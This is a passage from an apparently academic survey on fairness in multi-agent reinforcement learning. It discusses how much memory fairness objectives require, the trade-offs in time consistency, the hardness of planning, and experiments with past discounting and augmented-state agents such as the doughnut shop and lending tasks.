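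Pitis proves that an evaluator with Markov rewards cannot, in general, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, be time consistent, and be indifferent whenever all the objectives are. By Harsanyi's theorem, an evaluator that meets these requirements must value outcomes by a weighted sum of the objectives' values. After one step, each objective's future value is multiplied by its own discount factor, while the total future value is multiplied by a single one. With fixed weights, the total can equal the weighted sum only if all the discount factors are equal.

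The solution is to let the weights change, as in Millner and Heal's formula. After one day of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing for another day first is worth 2.68, so the agent starts working. Pitis adds one number to the state for each objective. This number is the product of the objective's discount factors so far, divided by the corresponding product for the total.

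This memory is much simpler than the one equality requires. If the discount factors are constant, the agent can compute the weights from the date alone, without knowing what anyone received. Pitis needs the extra numbers because discount factors may depend on the states and actions along the way. Under Hayashi's exponential rule, by contrast, the weights depend on how well each person has fared.

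Pitis is also uneasy about consistency. Constantine's weight falls below 1% after ten days, so the couple's plan soon reflects Patience's wishes almost entirely. If Constantine still cares about his present enjoyment on day ten, having discounted that day when the plan was made may be little comfort to him. A consistent agent follows the first day's preferences forever, and Pitis thinks later generations should not have to live by their ancestors' preferences.

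Pitis therefore proposes a compromise called historical discounting, which mixes the updated weights with fresh ones at every step so that earlier preferences still count but don't bind the agent forever. In one test, the agent gradually came to value occasional play. When it used only fresh weights, it played for five days and then once every ten days, a plan worth 2.64 by the first day's standards. When the updated weights made up 90% of the mix, it played once, worked for 14 days, and then played every ten days. This plan was worth 3.11 by the same standards, close to the maximum of 3.2.

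### Which requirement to give up

The table applies Zuber's requirements to rules for dividing units between Ann and Bob, assuming that both care only about their lifetime totals and that nobody discounts.

| Rule | Unanimity | Time consistency | History independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of lifetime totals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time-specific priority | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equality from now on | Yes, for the units still to come | No | Yes |
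| Lifetime priority | Yes | Yes | No |

Supporters of the plain sum can keep all three requirements if they give up equality between lives. Their best argument is that the past is a sunk cost, which works well for one person's choices but poorly for choices between people. Someone who has paid for a bad meal has no reason to finish it, because finishing it won't change what has happened. A society can't change the past either. But an evaluator who remembers that Ann got the first item isn't trying to recover a loss, and is using the past to see who has had less, which still bears on who should get the next item.

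Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020), in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity*, prove that if a continuous evaluation is also stationary and respects unanimity between generations, the distant future cannot affect how it ranks plans in which wellbeing settles at some level. For example, suppose wellbeing lies between 0 and 1. A discounted sum with γ = 0.9 ranks 23 generations at 0.5 followed by 0 forever above 23 generations at 0.4 followed by 1 forever.

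Time-specific priority avoids memory but can violate unanimity. Suppose one plan gives Ann and Bob 3 units each in a single period, and another gives them 1 unit each in both of two periods. Both people have more in total under the first plan. But adding the square roots of each person's units in each period gives the first plan a score of 2 × √3, or about 3.46, and the second a score of 4. Someone moved by Temkin's example of the two Jobs may accept this because they think a wretched period is bad even if the person would willingly accept it in exchange for a better one, but the evaluator must then be willing to overrule everybody affected.

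Giving up time consistency seems worst when the same people are present throughout. Bertha would have little reason to save if she expected the planner to return, and nobody could rely on the evaluator's promises. The objection is weaker when the people change. Millner and Heal consider a country that discovers oil and decides in each generation how much to extract. They predict that each generation will weigh the future afresh, but they do not present this as an ideal.

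For anyone who cares about equality between whole lives, history independence is therefore the most reasonable requirement to drop. State augmentation drops it too, although this can be easy to miss because the method makes the past part of the present state. Those who place fairness in the policy must, like the mother, either give up time consistency or remember chances that were not realized.

An evaluator who remembers must also decide when the relevant past begins. For the twins, the date of the inheritance is an obvious starting point. Many reinforcement-learning agents, however, work in episodes and start each one with no record of earlier ones. If the same people return in the next episode, clearing the record has the same effect as the planner's second visit to Ada and Bertha.

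## How much memory each concern needs

An evaluator who takes the past into account rarely needs all of it. To honour its duty to keep the clinic, for example, the city only needs to know whether the clinic is open. Other concerns need a record that grows for as long as the process runs. The size of the record matters because an agent has to learn or compute what to do for every combination of the record and the rest of the state.

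### When a finite memory is enough

Alamdari and colleagues prove exactly when adding a finite memory to the state can make the stakeholders' status depend only on the present state. The status is the list of the stakeholders' levels after a given history. Their proof uses finite automata, which are machines that classify strings of symbols. An automaton has a finite number of internal states and starts in one of them. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and its current state and the symbol determine its next state. It accepts the string if it ends in one of the states designated as accepting. A set of strings is a regular language if some automaton accepts exactly those strings.

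Here each symbol is one step of the history, meaning an action and the state that follows. For example, an automaton that recognises the histories in which Ann has received at least two items needs three states: "none", "one" and "two or more". Each item for Ann moves the automaton forward one state until it reaches "two or more", the only accepting state, where it stays.

A finite memory is enough if and only if the status meets two conditions:

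- it takes only finitely many values over all possible histories;
- for each value, the histories with that value form a regular language.

If both conditions hold, each status has its own automaton. The designer can run all the automata side by side and use the list of their current states as the memory. Every history has exactly one status, so exactly one automaton is in an accepting state at any time, and that automaton identifies the status.

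Conversely, suppose a finite memory is enough. Then there are finitely many pairs of a physical state and a memory state. Each pair determines the status, so the status can take only finitely many values. These pairs can also serve as the states of an automaton, which recognises a particular value when the pairs with that value are its accepting states.

The proof shows that a memory exists, but the memory it constructs can be much larger than necessary. Suppose Ann's status is "none", "one" or "two or more", and three automata each count to two. Their states have 27 combinations, but only three ever occur.

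### Thresholds, ratchets and equality

Thresholds need little memory. If each person should have three items, the state needs only a count for each person that stops at three, because having more than three makes no difference to the evaluation. A full count can take infinitely many values if the process never ends, but the capped count takes only four. Alamdari and colleagues point out that, for the reward, only the welfare has to be computable from the present state, not every stakeholder's status, so the designer can leave out any information the welfare function doesn't use.

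A ratchet on a benefit that people either have or lack needs one bit of memory per person. If the benefit has several levels, the memory holds the highest level each person has reached, so it is finite if the number of levels is finite. A pension that can rise forever would need unlimited memory.

Checking exact equality over an unlimited horizon also requires unlimited memory. Suppose the evaluator asks only whether Ann and Bob have received the same number of items. There are only two possible answers, but the histories that end in equality do not form a regular language. Suppose the memory has 1,000 states, and take the 1,001 histories in which Bob has received nothing and Ann has received 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 1,000 items. At least two of these histories must lead to the same memory state, perhaps those with 300 and 700 items. If Bob then receives 300 items, he and Ann are equal in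 the first case but not the second, and the evaluator cannot tell the cases apart because its memory is the same in both. The same argument works for any finite number of memory states.

The problem disappears if the length of the process is limited, because the totals can then take only finitely many values. It also disappears if the evaluator cares only about equality within each year, because the count can restart every January.

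Acting fairly can take less memory than judging fairness. An agent that alternates between Ann and Bob needs to remember only who received the last item. But as Skalse and Abate argued, a reward should also rank policies that fall short of the best one. If an agent in training has given Ann 700 items in a row, the name of the last recipient doesn't show how far behind Bob is.

### Five people and 100 steps

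With a fixed horizon, every record is finite, so the question is how large it is. Suppose there are five people and 100 steps, and at each step either one person or nobody receives an item. Alamdari and colleagues use the same numbers in a simulated doughnut shop, where a doughnut is wasted if the chosen customer is not at the counter.

| What the memory records | What it is enough for | Number of possible records |
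|---|---|---|
| The whole history | Any concern | About 6.5 × 10⁷⁷ |
| Each person's total | Any welfare function of the final totals | 96,560,646 |
| Each person's total, up to 20 | The smallest final total | 4,084,101 |
| Each person's total, up to 3 | Whether each person has had three items | 1,024 |
| One bit per person | A ratchet on a benefit that people have or lack | 32 |

Each step has six possible outcomes, so there are 6¹⁰⁰ histories. The running totals are five whole numbers that add up to at most 100, and there are 105!/(100! × 5!) such lists. For an evaluator who cares only about the smallest final total, each person's count can stop at 20, because 100 items cannot give all five people more than 20 each, and that leaves 21⁵ records. The counts in the last two rows are 4⁵ and 2⁵.

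The whole history takes only 33 bytes to store, but an agent that treats every history as a separate state will almost never see the same state twice, so it can't learn from experience what to do there. The physical state adds to the number of states. In the doughnut shop, it shows which of the five customers are at the counter, which multiplies the number by 32. This gives about 3.1 billion combined states with running totals, compared with 32,768 with counts capped at three.

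Because some steps give nobody an item, the step number can't be worked out from the totals. If the state must also include the step number, there are about 1.7 billion possible combinations of step number and totals, before counting the physical states.

The number of people matters even more than the number of steps. Storing one bit for each of 100 people allows about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible records. If the evaluator compares groups instead of individuals, the record can be far smaller. In a simulated lending task, Alamdari and colleagues compare the number of loans two groups have received over 40 steps. The gap between the groups can take only 81 values, however many applicants there are.

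Even an impartial evaluator needs names in the record, because the memory has to show who is behind.

### Benefits that are not whole items

If benefits or burdens can be any real number, running totals can take infinitely many values even within a few steps, so no finite memory can reproduce them exactly. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives a workplace safety example. For 30 days, a company assigns three workers to three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. More skilled workers get a smaller dose from the same task. Harm rises steeply around a daily dose of 25 and around a monthly total of 400.

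Suppose the most skilled worker always does the most toxic task, and the least skilled worker does the least toxic one. Ignoring random variation, the daily doses are 17.5, 10 and 8, all below 25. But over the month the most skilled worker accumulates 525. If the second most skilled worker takes over the most toxic task for a day, their dose that day is 28. The evaluator can judge daily harm without memory, but to judge monthly harm it needs three running totals. Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods deal with harm on one timescale at a time, while a responsible employer has to consider several at once. Giving older doses geometrically less weight would keep the totals bounded, but they could still take infinitely many values.

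Discounting future benefits can cause a similar problem even when people receive whole items. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the agent can choose a reward of 0 or 2⁻ʰ at each step h, H steps can produce 2ᴴ different totals. A discount factor of one half has the same effect when each item is worth one unit. Every history then has its own total, so recording the total instead of the history saves no memory.

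A threshold can still need only a small memory. In an earlier example, the evaluator has γ = 0.5 and thinks Bob needs a discounted total of 0.75. The memory can hold the amount Bob still needs, measured in units of the next step, instead of his total so far. This amount starts at 0.75. After each step, we subtract what Bob received and double the result, because an item is worth half as much at the next step.

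If Ann gets the first item and Bob the second, the amount Bob still needs goes from 0.75 to 1.5 and then to 1. If Bob also gets the third item, the amount falls to 0 and he has enough. If he misses it, the amount rises to 2, and he can reach the threshold only by getting every later item. He can't reach it from any amount above 2. Only six situations are possible: Bob still needs 0.75, 1, 1.5 or 2, he has enough, or he can no longer get enough.

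*Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to many thresholds at once. Its automata identify which of several ranges a discounted total falls into when rewards are whole numbers within fixed limits. Running a separate automaton for every threshold, as in the proof by Alamdari and colleagues, would make the memory grow exponentially with the number of ranges. Bertrand and colleagues avoid this because the amounts still needed for different thresholds move further apart at every step. After a short time, at most one threshold is undecided, so the memory needs to track only that one.

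Such automata exist for every rational threshold only if 1/γ is a whole number, where γ is the discount factor. A discount factor of 0.5 works, but with 0.9 there are thresholds that no finite automaton can handle. A designer who chose 0.9 for computational convenience could make a simple sufficiency concern impossible to track exactly over an unlimited horizon.

### The smallest memory for a given evaluator

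The examples so far used a different shortcut for each concern. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, by William Haskell, gives a general rule for finding the smallest memory. The rule merges histories that end in the same physical state if the evaluator treats them alike whatever follows. The designer works backwards from the end, where histories are equivalent if they have the same utility. One step earlier, they are equivalent if they also lead to equivalent histories after every possible next step, and so on back to the start.

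The cap of 20 in the table comes from this kind of reasoning, and it can fall as the end approaches. Suppose one step remains and the smallest of the five totals is 3. The final minimum can be at most 4, so it doesn't matter whether another person has 4 items or 40. Automata theorists use the same idea to find the smallest automaton for a regular language. They merge two strings if adding the same ending to both always gives two strings in the language or two outside it.

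Haskell proves that this memory is minimal. Any other memory that supports a step-by-step calculation of the same utilities must distinguish every pair of histories that this one distinguishes. If it also distinguishes other pairs, it contains unnecessary detail.

However, the minimal memory for reproducing utilities can be larger than the reward requires. Suppose the evaluator values a history by the total number of items given to everyone. A history with five items is better than one with three whenever the same plan follows both, so Haskell's rule assigns them different memory states, and the memory must include the running sum. But a reward of one point per item expresses the same utility without memory. The rule also applies to one utility function at a time, so a memory that is minimal when welfare is the smallest total may be useless for another welfare function.

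Haskell assumes a finite horizon and a finite number of physical states, which the person's decisions do not affect. Consumption can take any value between zero and a fixed maximum, and preferences must be continuous. A sharp threshold violates continuity when benefits can vary by tiny amounts, although the rule for merging histories still makes sense when people receive whole items. The memory covers only what matters to the evaluator. If two histories are equally good but one used up the budget, the state must also include the remaining budget, because it limits what the agent can do next.

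An objective that needs little memory isn't necessarily a sum, either. In Haskell's recursion, one function turns the uncertain future into a single value, and another combines that value with present consumption. Expected value and addition are one possible pair, but a cautious evaluator could instead value the future by its worst possible outcome. Dynamic programming would still work, but standard algorithms that maximise an expected sum of rewards would optimise a different objective.

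### How hard it is to plan with the record

Even with the right memory, finding the best policy can take too long. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) prove that maximising expected Nash welfare, the expected geometric mean of the people's returns over a history, is APX-hard. This means that even getting within a certain fixed ratio of the best value is NP-hard.

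The proof starts from a problem known to be hard, dividing indivisible goods among people who value them differently. The agent sees the goods one at a time and chooses who gets each one. Nothing in this environment is random, so the difficulty doesn't come from uncertainty. An efficient algorithm does exist for the ex ante measure, the welfare of the expected returns, so ex post fairness is computationally harder.

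Planning would be easier without the record, but expected welfare can be much lower. In an example from Fan and colleagues, one of n people receives a unit at random. The agent then chooses one person to leave out and gives everyone else a unit. With a record, it leaves out the person who already has a unit, so everyone ends up with one and Nash welfare is 1. Without a record, it chooses that person with probability 1/n, and otherwise someone has nothing and welfare is 0. With five people, expected welfare falls from 1 to 0.2.

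Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, show how to plan with running totals. Let s be the physical state, R the list of discounted totals so far, t the number of steps left and T the total number of steps. The best achievable expected welfare is

V(s, R, t) = maxₐ E[V(s′, R + γ^(T−t) r(s, a), t − 1)],

where r(s, a) is the list of benefits from the next action. When no steps are left, V is simply the welfare of R. The formula contains no separate reward for each step, because the totals carry all the benefits forward to the end.

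A planner has to consider past benefits as well as future ones. Suppose welfare is the product of two people's total benefits, and the planner can choose between future benefits of (1, 1) and (10, 0). If nobody has received anything yet, the first choice is better, with a welfare of 1 instead of 0. But if the totals so far are (0, 10), the second choice is better, because the final totals will be (10, 10) instead of (1, 11), with a welfare of 100 instead of 11.

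Peng and colleagues round each total down to a grid to keep the number of totals manageable. For a smooth welfare function and a fixed number of people, they can get as close to the best policy as they like without the running time growing exponentially with the horizon. This is compatible with the hardness result because they hold the number of people constant and accept a small error. But the running time rises quickly with the number of people. With five people, a grid ten times finer has about 100,000 times as many points.

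The grid also has to be fine enough to register small benefits. If someone receives 0.9 at every step and the algorithm rounds down to a whole number each time, the record stays at zero. Smoothness also matters, because rounding can move a total across a threshold. If a person counts as having enough only at 3 units or more, rounding 3.0 down to 2.9 reverses the verdict. Bertrand and colleagues can handle such jumps exactly for one discounted total when 1/γ is a whole number. Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in the sizes of the numbers involved, such as the largest reward. They also prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, so a fast algorithm for every case is unlikely.

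*Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, a recent paper on agents that receive credit for the best of k attempts, also finds that approximation is much easier than an exact solution. It gives an efficient approximation but proves that exact planning is intractable, because even computing the exact value of a given policy is hard.

*Strong and Compact Policies for Submodular Markov Decision Processes* (Rohwedder and Zenklusen, 2026) considers rewards with diminishing returns, where an item adds less value the more the agent has already collected. Lifetime priority has this property, since each further item for Ann adds less to the square root of her total. The smaller of two totals does not, because an item for Ann can become more valuable once Bob has one.

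Before their work, the best guarantee for such problems was within a factor proportional to the horizon H of the optimum. Their polynomial-time algorithm reduces this factor to order H^ε for any ε above zero. With ε = 0.5, for example, the factor grows with the square root of the horizon. They also find a trade-off between the strength of the guarantee and the number of past visits the agent's decisions depend on, so a designer who chooses a shorter memory can know how much weaker the guarantee will be. These are worst-case guarantees, and an algorithm may do much better on a particular problem.

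### Observing and keeping the record

Even a small record that is easy to plan with is useless if nobody can measure what goes into it. An ordinary agent needs its reward only during training, because its policy depends only on the state. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that an agent whose policy also depends on running totals must keep measuring everyone's benefits after training ends.

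This can be expensive. Researchers who train robots to fold clothes or handle liquids sometimes use extra equipment, such as thermal cameras and motion capture, to compute the reward. An ordinary robot can work without this equipment after training, but a robot that needs running totals would have to keep it. Similarly, a vaccine programme can easily count the doses it delivers, but measuring how much illness they prevent in each country would be much harder.

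Vamplew and Foale show with an example that an agent should plan for missing measurements. Suppose a risky first action gives four units to either Ann or Bob at random, and the agent then gives four units to one of them. If it can see who got the first four, it can give the next four to the other person, so the smaller total is 4. If it can't, it guesses correctly half the time, and the smaller total averages 2. A safe first action leads to three units for each person, so the agent should take the risky action if it will be able to see who got the first four units, and the safe one otherwise.

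When each person's benefit can't be measured, Vamplew and Foale suggest that the agent use a model to predict it. In the example, the model would predict two units for each person after the risky action, although one has four and the other none. An agent that learned with true measurements would still take the risky action and then have to guess. An agent that also used the predictions in training could learn to take the safe action. Predictions cause no such loss if each action always produces the same benefits.

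The designer must also decide who keeps the record. The record changes only in response to actions and states, so an auditor who sees these can check it by recomputing it. If the record contains predicted benefits, the auditor needs to check the prediction model too.

Compressing the record makes it harder to change the goal later. If the memory stops counting at three items and a government then raises the minimum to four, nobody can tell from the memory who already has four. A complete history takes little storage, so the organisation running the agent can keep it for auditors and later policy changes, and give the agent only the short summary it needs for planning.

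## Whether agents learn fairness with memory, and whether they may forget

A record of the past makes it possible to reward fairness, but an agent still has to learn how to act on that record. In experiments, agents have learned to do this over tens or hundreds of steps. Over thousands of steps, agents with complete records did badly, and agents that gradually forgot the past did better. But forgetting also changes what counts as fair, because an early deprivation eventually stops affecting the assessment.

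### Doughnuts and loans

In the doughnut shop that Alamdari and colleagues simulated, each of the five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8 at each of the 100 steps. The agent earns nothing if it wastes a doughnut on an absent customer. Otherwise, its reward is the sum of ln(1 + n) over all customers, where n is the number of doughnuts a customer has had so far. This favours equal shares. The reward is 5 × ln 21 = 15.2 if each customer has had 20 doughnuts, but ln 101 = 4.6 if one customer has had all 100.

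The agents were deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate how much reward will follow each possible action. They differed in their memory:

- "Full" stores each customer's total.
- "Min" stores each total minus the smallest total.
- "Reset" stores the totals but sets them all to zero whenever they are equal.
- "RNN" has no designed record. It is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step and learns what to keep.
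- "FairQCM" stores the totals and also trains on imaginary experiences.

Min and Reset shrink the record but leave out information that affects the reward. A customer's first doughnut adds 0.69 to the sum and their 21st adds 0.05, but an agent that sees only differences can't tell these cases apart.

FairQCM relies on the record not affecting who comes to the counter. Suppose Ann has had three doughnuts and Bob one, and the agent gives Bob the next doughnut. The designer knows how the memory and the reward work, so the algorithm can also calculate what would have happened if Ann had already had four and Bob two. It then trains on both the real and the imaginary experience. In the doughnut shop, it generated up to 32 imaginary experiences per step by raising each of the five totals by one or two (2⁵ = 32).

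The algorithm has to choose the imaginary records before it sees the result of the action. If it created extra examples only after winning a lottery, the agent would overestimate its chance of winning. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, with this precaution, a version that stores its estimates in a table converges to the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate declines suitably. The method works only with algorithms that can learn from experience their current policy did not produce.

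Over ten runs of 1,000 episodes each, FairQCM accumulated more welfare than the other learning agents. The recurrent network did better than some of the designed memories and learned sooner not to waste doughnuts. FairQCM also did best in a smaller version with three customers, 12 steps and a table instead of a network.

Every agent in these comparisons took the same number of steps in the shop, but FairQCM used more computation, with 2,048 experiences in each training update against 64 for Full, Min and Reset. The extra computation is reasonable if real experience is scarce, as it would be in a vaccine programme. The welfare score reflects waste as well as fairness. Near the end of an episode, giving a doughnut to a customer who already has 19 instead of one who has 21 raises that step's reward by about 0.004, whereas wasting it lowers the reward by about 15.

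In the lending task, a bank grants one loan at each of 40 steps. The applicants form two groups of two, and their chances of repaying start at 0.5 in one group and 0.9 in the other. Each repayment raises an applicant's chance by 0.1 and each default lowers it by 0.1, within limits. The reward is the negative of the gap between the two groups' loan totals, and the bank incurs a large penalty if it misses a 10% profit margin. FairQCM stored only the gap here, and again came first.

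Every agent reached the profit target. This was not a demanding test of whether fairness and profit conflict, because equal lending is profitable at the start, when a loan to the first group breaks even on average and a loan to the second earns 0.8 units.

### Forgetting over 10,000 steps

Kumar and Yeoh (2025) experiment with much longer episodes in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*. At each step, the agent gives two items to two of ten people. The benefit a person gets from an item equals their need, which is a random number between 0 and 1 for eight of the people but always between 0.8 and 1 for the two advantaged people. An agent that maximises total benefit will therefore keep choosing those two.

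The agent sees everyone's current need and a record Z of each person's past benefits. After a step in which a person receives benefit u, their record changes from Z to

γₚZ + u,

where γₚ is the past discount. With γₚ = 1 the agent has full recall, and with γₚ = 0 the record contains only the latest step. Values in between are called past discounting, which gives older benefits geometrically less weight.

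Past discounting keeps the record within a fixed limit. Unrolling the update gives

Z = u(now) + γₚu(1 step ago) + γₚ²u(2 steps ago) + …

If no benefit exceeds u_max, the record can't exceed u_max(1 + γₚ + γₚ² + …) = u_max/(1 − γₚ), however long the process runs. With full recall, the total can grow by up to u_max at every step.

The half-life is the number of steps after which a benefit has half its original weight. It equals ln(½)/ln(γₚ).

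| Past discount γₚ | Half-life in steps | Limit on the record (u_max = 1) | Weight after 100 steps | Weight after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 | 0.003% | Almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 (full recall) | None | None | 100% | 100% |

Kumar and Yeoh tested these four discounts and γₚ = 0 with episodes of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps. The reward was 0.9 times the change in welfare plus 0.1 times the total benefit at that step. Welfare was either the smallest record or the sum of the logarithms of the records, which is the logarithm of Nash welfare. They ran each combination ten times using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, for a million steps per run.

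The measure of inequality was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same. It was calculated for every agent from people's true totals, without any forgetting. Agents with full recall did well in episodes of up to about 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps they did no better than agents with no memory. Agents that discounted the past kept learning fair policies. With γₚ = 0.999, they performed much like agents with full recall up to 1,000 steps and better in longer episodes. A discount of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but the smallest record required 0.99.

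The agent without memory did badly at every length, but its reward gave it little incentive to do better. At each step eight of the ten people receive nothing, so the smallest current benefit is always 0. When welfare was defined as the smallest record, this agent therefore never earned any reward for fairness.

### Why full recall failed

Kumar and Yeoh attribute the failure to the number of possible records. If we round each record to whole units, full recall over 10,000 steps allows about 10⁴⁰ combinations for ten people. With γₚ = 0.99, there are about 10²⁰, no matter how long the episode is.

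These counts can't be the whole explanation. Full recall worked at 500 steps, where there are about 10²⁷ combinations, and γₚ = 0.999 worked in longer episodes with up to 10³⁰. Even 10²⁰ is far more than the million steps of training, so every agent had to generalise from a tiny fraction of the possible records. Neural networks can often do this when similar records call for similar actions.

The task also has a simple solution that uses full recall, which is to always give the items to the two people with the lowest totals. This rule would keep the totals close together over any number of steps, so fairness over 10,000 steps doesn't require a complicated policy. It would lose some total benefit because it ignores people's needs.

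Growing inputs are another possible cause, because networks often perform poorly on numbers much larger than those they trained on. Kumar and Yeoh scaled the inputs to roughly their expected range, but this makes each item change the input less in longer episodes, so its effect is harder to detect. An equal split that ignores needs gives each person about 0.11 units per step, or 11 over 100 steps and 1,100 over 10,000. If these totals are scaled to 1, an item worth 0.5 changes the input by 0.045 in the short episode and by less than 0.0005 in the long one.

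They also tried storing each person's average benefit per step, which never exceeds 1. Full recall still got much worse from 5,000 steps onwards, so large inputs aren't the only problem. But averaging also weakens the reward, because after t steps a new item changes the average by only about 1/t of its value. Kumar and Yeoh note that this leaves the agent with tiny fairness rewards for most of a long episode.

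Something similar happens with Nash welfare when the agent stores totals. An item worth u raises the logarithm of a person's total z by about u/z. The reward for fairness is then about 0.9u/z, compared with 0.1u for total benefit. The two are equal when z is 9, but when z is 900 the fairness reward is a hundred times smaller than the reward for total benefit. Even a perfect learner would therefore give equality less weight as the totals grew, so some of the apparent failure to learn may be a correct response to the reward.

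This objection doesn't apply when welfare is the smallest total, because raising that total by one unit is worth 0.9 however large it already is. Always choosing the two advantaged people earns about 0.18 per step, while the equal split that ignores needs earns about 0.21. A good learner should have preferred the equal split at every horizon, so the agent did fail to learn here.

Limited experience probably contributed. A million steps make up 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps, so an agent with full recall sees the totals typical of the end of a long episode only about 100 times. With γₚ = 0.99, the record settles into its usual range after a few hundred steps, and the agent then practises in similar situations for the rest of the episode. Kumar and Yeoh report that some of the failing agents seemed to be catching up when training stopped, and they accept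 that full recall should work with enough time. Their results therefore support past discounting as a way to learn faster but do not show that it is necessary.

An alternative is to store only the differences between totals, as Min does, but Kumar and Yeoh did not test it. When welfare is the smallest total, subtracting that total from everyone's record loses no relevant information, because an item's effect on the minimum depends only on the differences. With Nash welfare, the subtraction does lose relevant information, as in the doughnut shop.

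Kumar and Yeoh also consider memories that multiply the list of records by a fixed matrix A at each step and then add the new benefits. They cite a theorem from control theory that such a memory always stays bounded if and only if every eigenvalue of A has magnitude below 1. This condition covers every possible sequence of benefits, including those from very unfair policies. Differences between people can grow without limit if an agent favours the same people forever, but they stay small if it treats everyone equally. An agent that learns to be fair early may therefore keep these differences small even without the guarantee.

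More varied experience might help as well. Siddique and colleagues (2026) took agents trained only to maximise total reward and adjusted their choices with a second network that takes the running totals as input. The second network learned mostly from what the original agents did. In a simulated farm with four crops, one PPO agent earned 700.15 of its 700.32 points from a single crop. The adjustment raised its total to 804, but the worst crop still brought in 0.03 points. An agent trained for fairness from the start earned 483 points in total and 52 from its worst crop. Since the original agent rarely harvested the other crops, the second network had few examples of balanced records to learn from. FairQCM's imaginary experiences address this kind of gap. The same adjustment worked much better in a simulation of sea otters and abalone, where it produced the most balanced populations of any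 method tested.

Some designers may be able to avoid reinforcement learning. *Trading Utility for Dynamic Fairness in Multiple Resource Division with Sequential Demand* (2026) trains a network to choose each allocation from all earlier demands and allocations. The training program samples a sequence of demands, runs the network through it, scores the fairness of each step, and adjusts the network using the whole sequence. The network learns directly how an early allocation affects later scores, rather than by trial and error. The method requires a good simulation of demand and a fairness score that the program can compute.

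### What an agent forgets

Suppose one item arrives at each step and Bob gets the first 500. From then on, the agent gives each item to whoever has the lower record. With full recall, Ann gets the next 500 items. With γₚ = 0.99, she gets only 69 before their records are equal, because Bob's record shrinks while hers grows. After that they roughly take turns, and Ann stays 431 items behind.

If Ann had missed 5,000 items instead of 500, she would still get only 69. Bob's record can't exceed 100, so the agent can't distinguish a very long deprivation from a moderately long one. Ann can recover at most one half-life's worth of items, which is seven when γₚ = 0.9.

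Forgetting can also create inequality. Suppose Ann gets 100 items and then Bob gets 100. Their totals are equal, but with γₚ = 0.99 Ann's record is about 23 and Bob's is about 63, so the agent gives the next 34 items to Ann.

Kumar and Yeoh compare past discounting to the usual discounting of future rewards, but the two imply opposite weights for the past. Suppose an evaluator compares people's lifetime utilities, discounted from the start by a factor β per step. A benefit at step t then has weight βᵗ, and one k steps earlier has weight βᵗ⁻ᵏ, which is β⁻ᵏ times as much. Time consistency requires the evaluator to keep these relative weights, as Hayashi's updating rule does. With β = 0.99, a benefit from 69 steps ago therefore counts twice as much as one now, whereas past discounting with γₚ = 0.99 makes it count half as much.

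An evaluator who discounts both the past and the future can change their mind without learning anything new. Suppose an item's weight halves with each step away from the present, Ann gets the first item and Bob the second, and the evaluator wants to raise the smaller of their discounted totals. Before the first step, Ann's item has a weight of 1 and Bob's has a weight of ½, so the evaluator plans to give the third item to Bob. At the third step, Ann's item has a weight of ¼ and Bob's has a weight of ½, so the evaluator gives the third item to Ann instead.

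An agent whose reward depends from the start on a discounted record can still pursue its goal consistently, but that goal is equality in recent benefits rather than equality between whole lives.

The experiments barely test the downside of this change. The same two people were advantaged throughout, so anyone who was behind recently was also behind overall. A harder test would remove the advantage halfway through an episode and check whether the agent made up for the first half. Kumar and Yeoh judged every agent by its true totals, so they treated forgetting as an aid to learning rather than as the standard of fairness.

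A designer could instead have the agent forget everything older than a certain number of steps. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* allows for such a window because it defines its fairness measures over a history between any two times. A deprivation counts fully while it is inside the window and not at all afterwards. A window also needs more memory than past discounting, which stores only one number per person. The agent has to store each step in the window separately so that it knows what to subtract when that step leaves.

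### Whether people discount past unfairness

Kumar and Yeoh defend past discounting by appealing to human judgement, arguing that people think about distant events more abstractly, value distant outcomes less, and forgive old wrongs more readily. The psychology they cite is related, but it doesn't address how an allocator should divide goods after an unequal past. Wohl and McGrath studied willingness to forgive an interpersonal wrong, and Li and colleagues studied how victims and perpetrators respond to violence between groups.

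Forgiveness is also up to the person who was wronged. If Ann forgives Bob, she may choose not to ask for more, but an agent that forgets her losses makes that choice for her. Often there is nothing to forgive, because Bob did nothing wrong by receiving items.

Kumar and Yeoh cite Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue for the claim that people value distant outcomes less, but this is the same review that found little support for the discounted sum. Even if people did discount past unfairness at a constant rate, it would not follow that they should.

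A better reason to discount the past is that some benefits wear off. A meal from last month doesn't relieve today's hunger, and the protection from a vaccine may fade. In such cases the record should measure how much of the benefit remains, and the designer can choose γₚ to match how fast the benefit fades. This argument doesn't apply to lasting benefits, such as an education.

Kumar and Yeoh's other argument concerns latecomers. Suppose Alice is the only participant for ten steps, and then Bob joins. With full recall, the agent may give Bob everything until he catches up, which seems unfair to Alice. Past discounting shortens this period. But discounting would shorten it just as much if Bob had been there from the start and received nothing. It would be better to start both records when Bob arrives, because the reason Bob has less matters here, not how long ago he fell behind.

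### Keeping track of debts

A record of debts can handle latecomers without discarding history. The idea comes from *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026), which studies groups that share resources such as computers. In its example, three groups each contribute one unit per round. The first two want two units every round, while the third wants nothing for two rounds and then wants six units.

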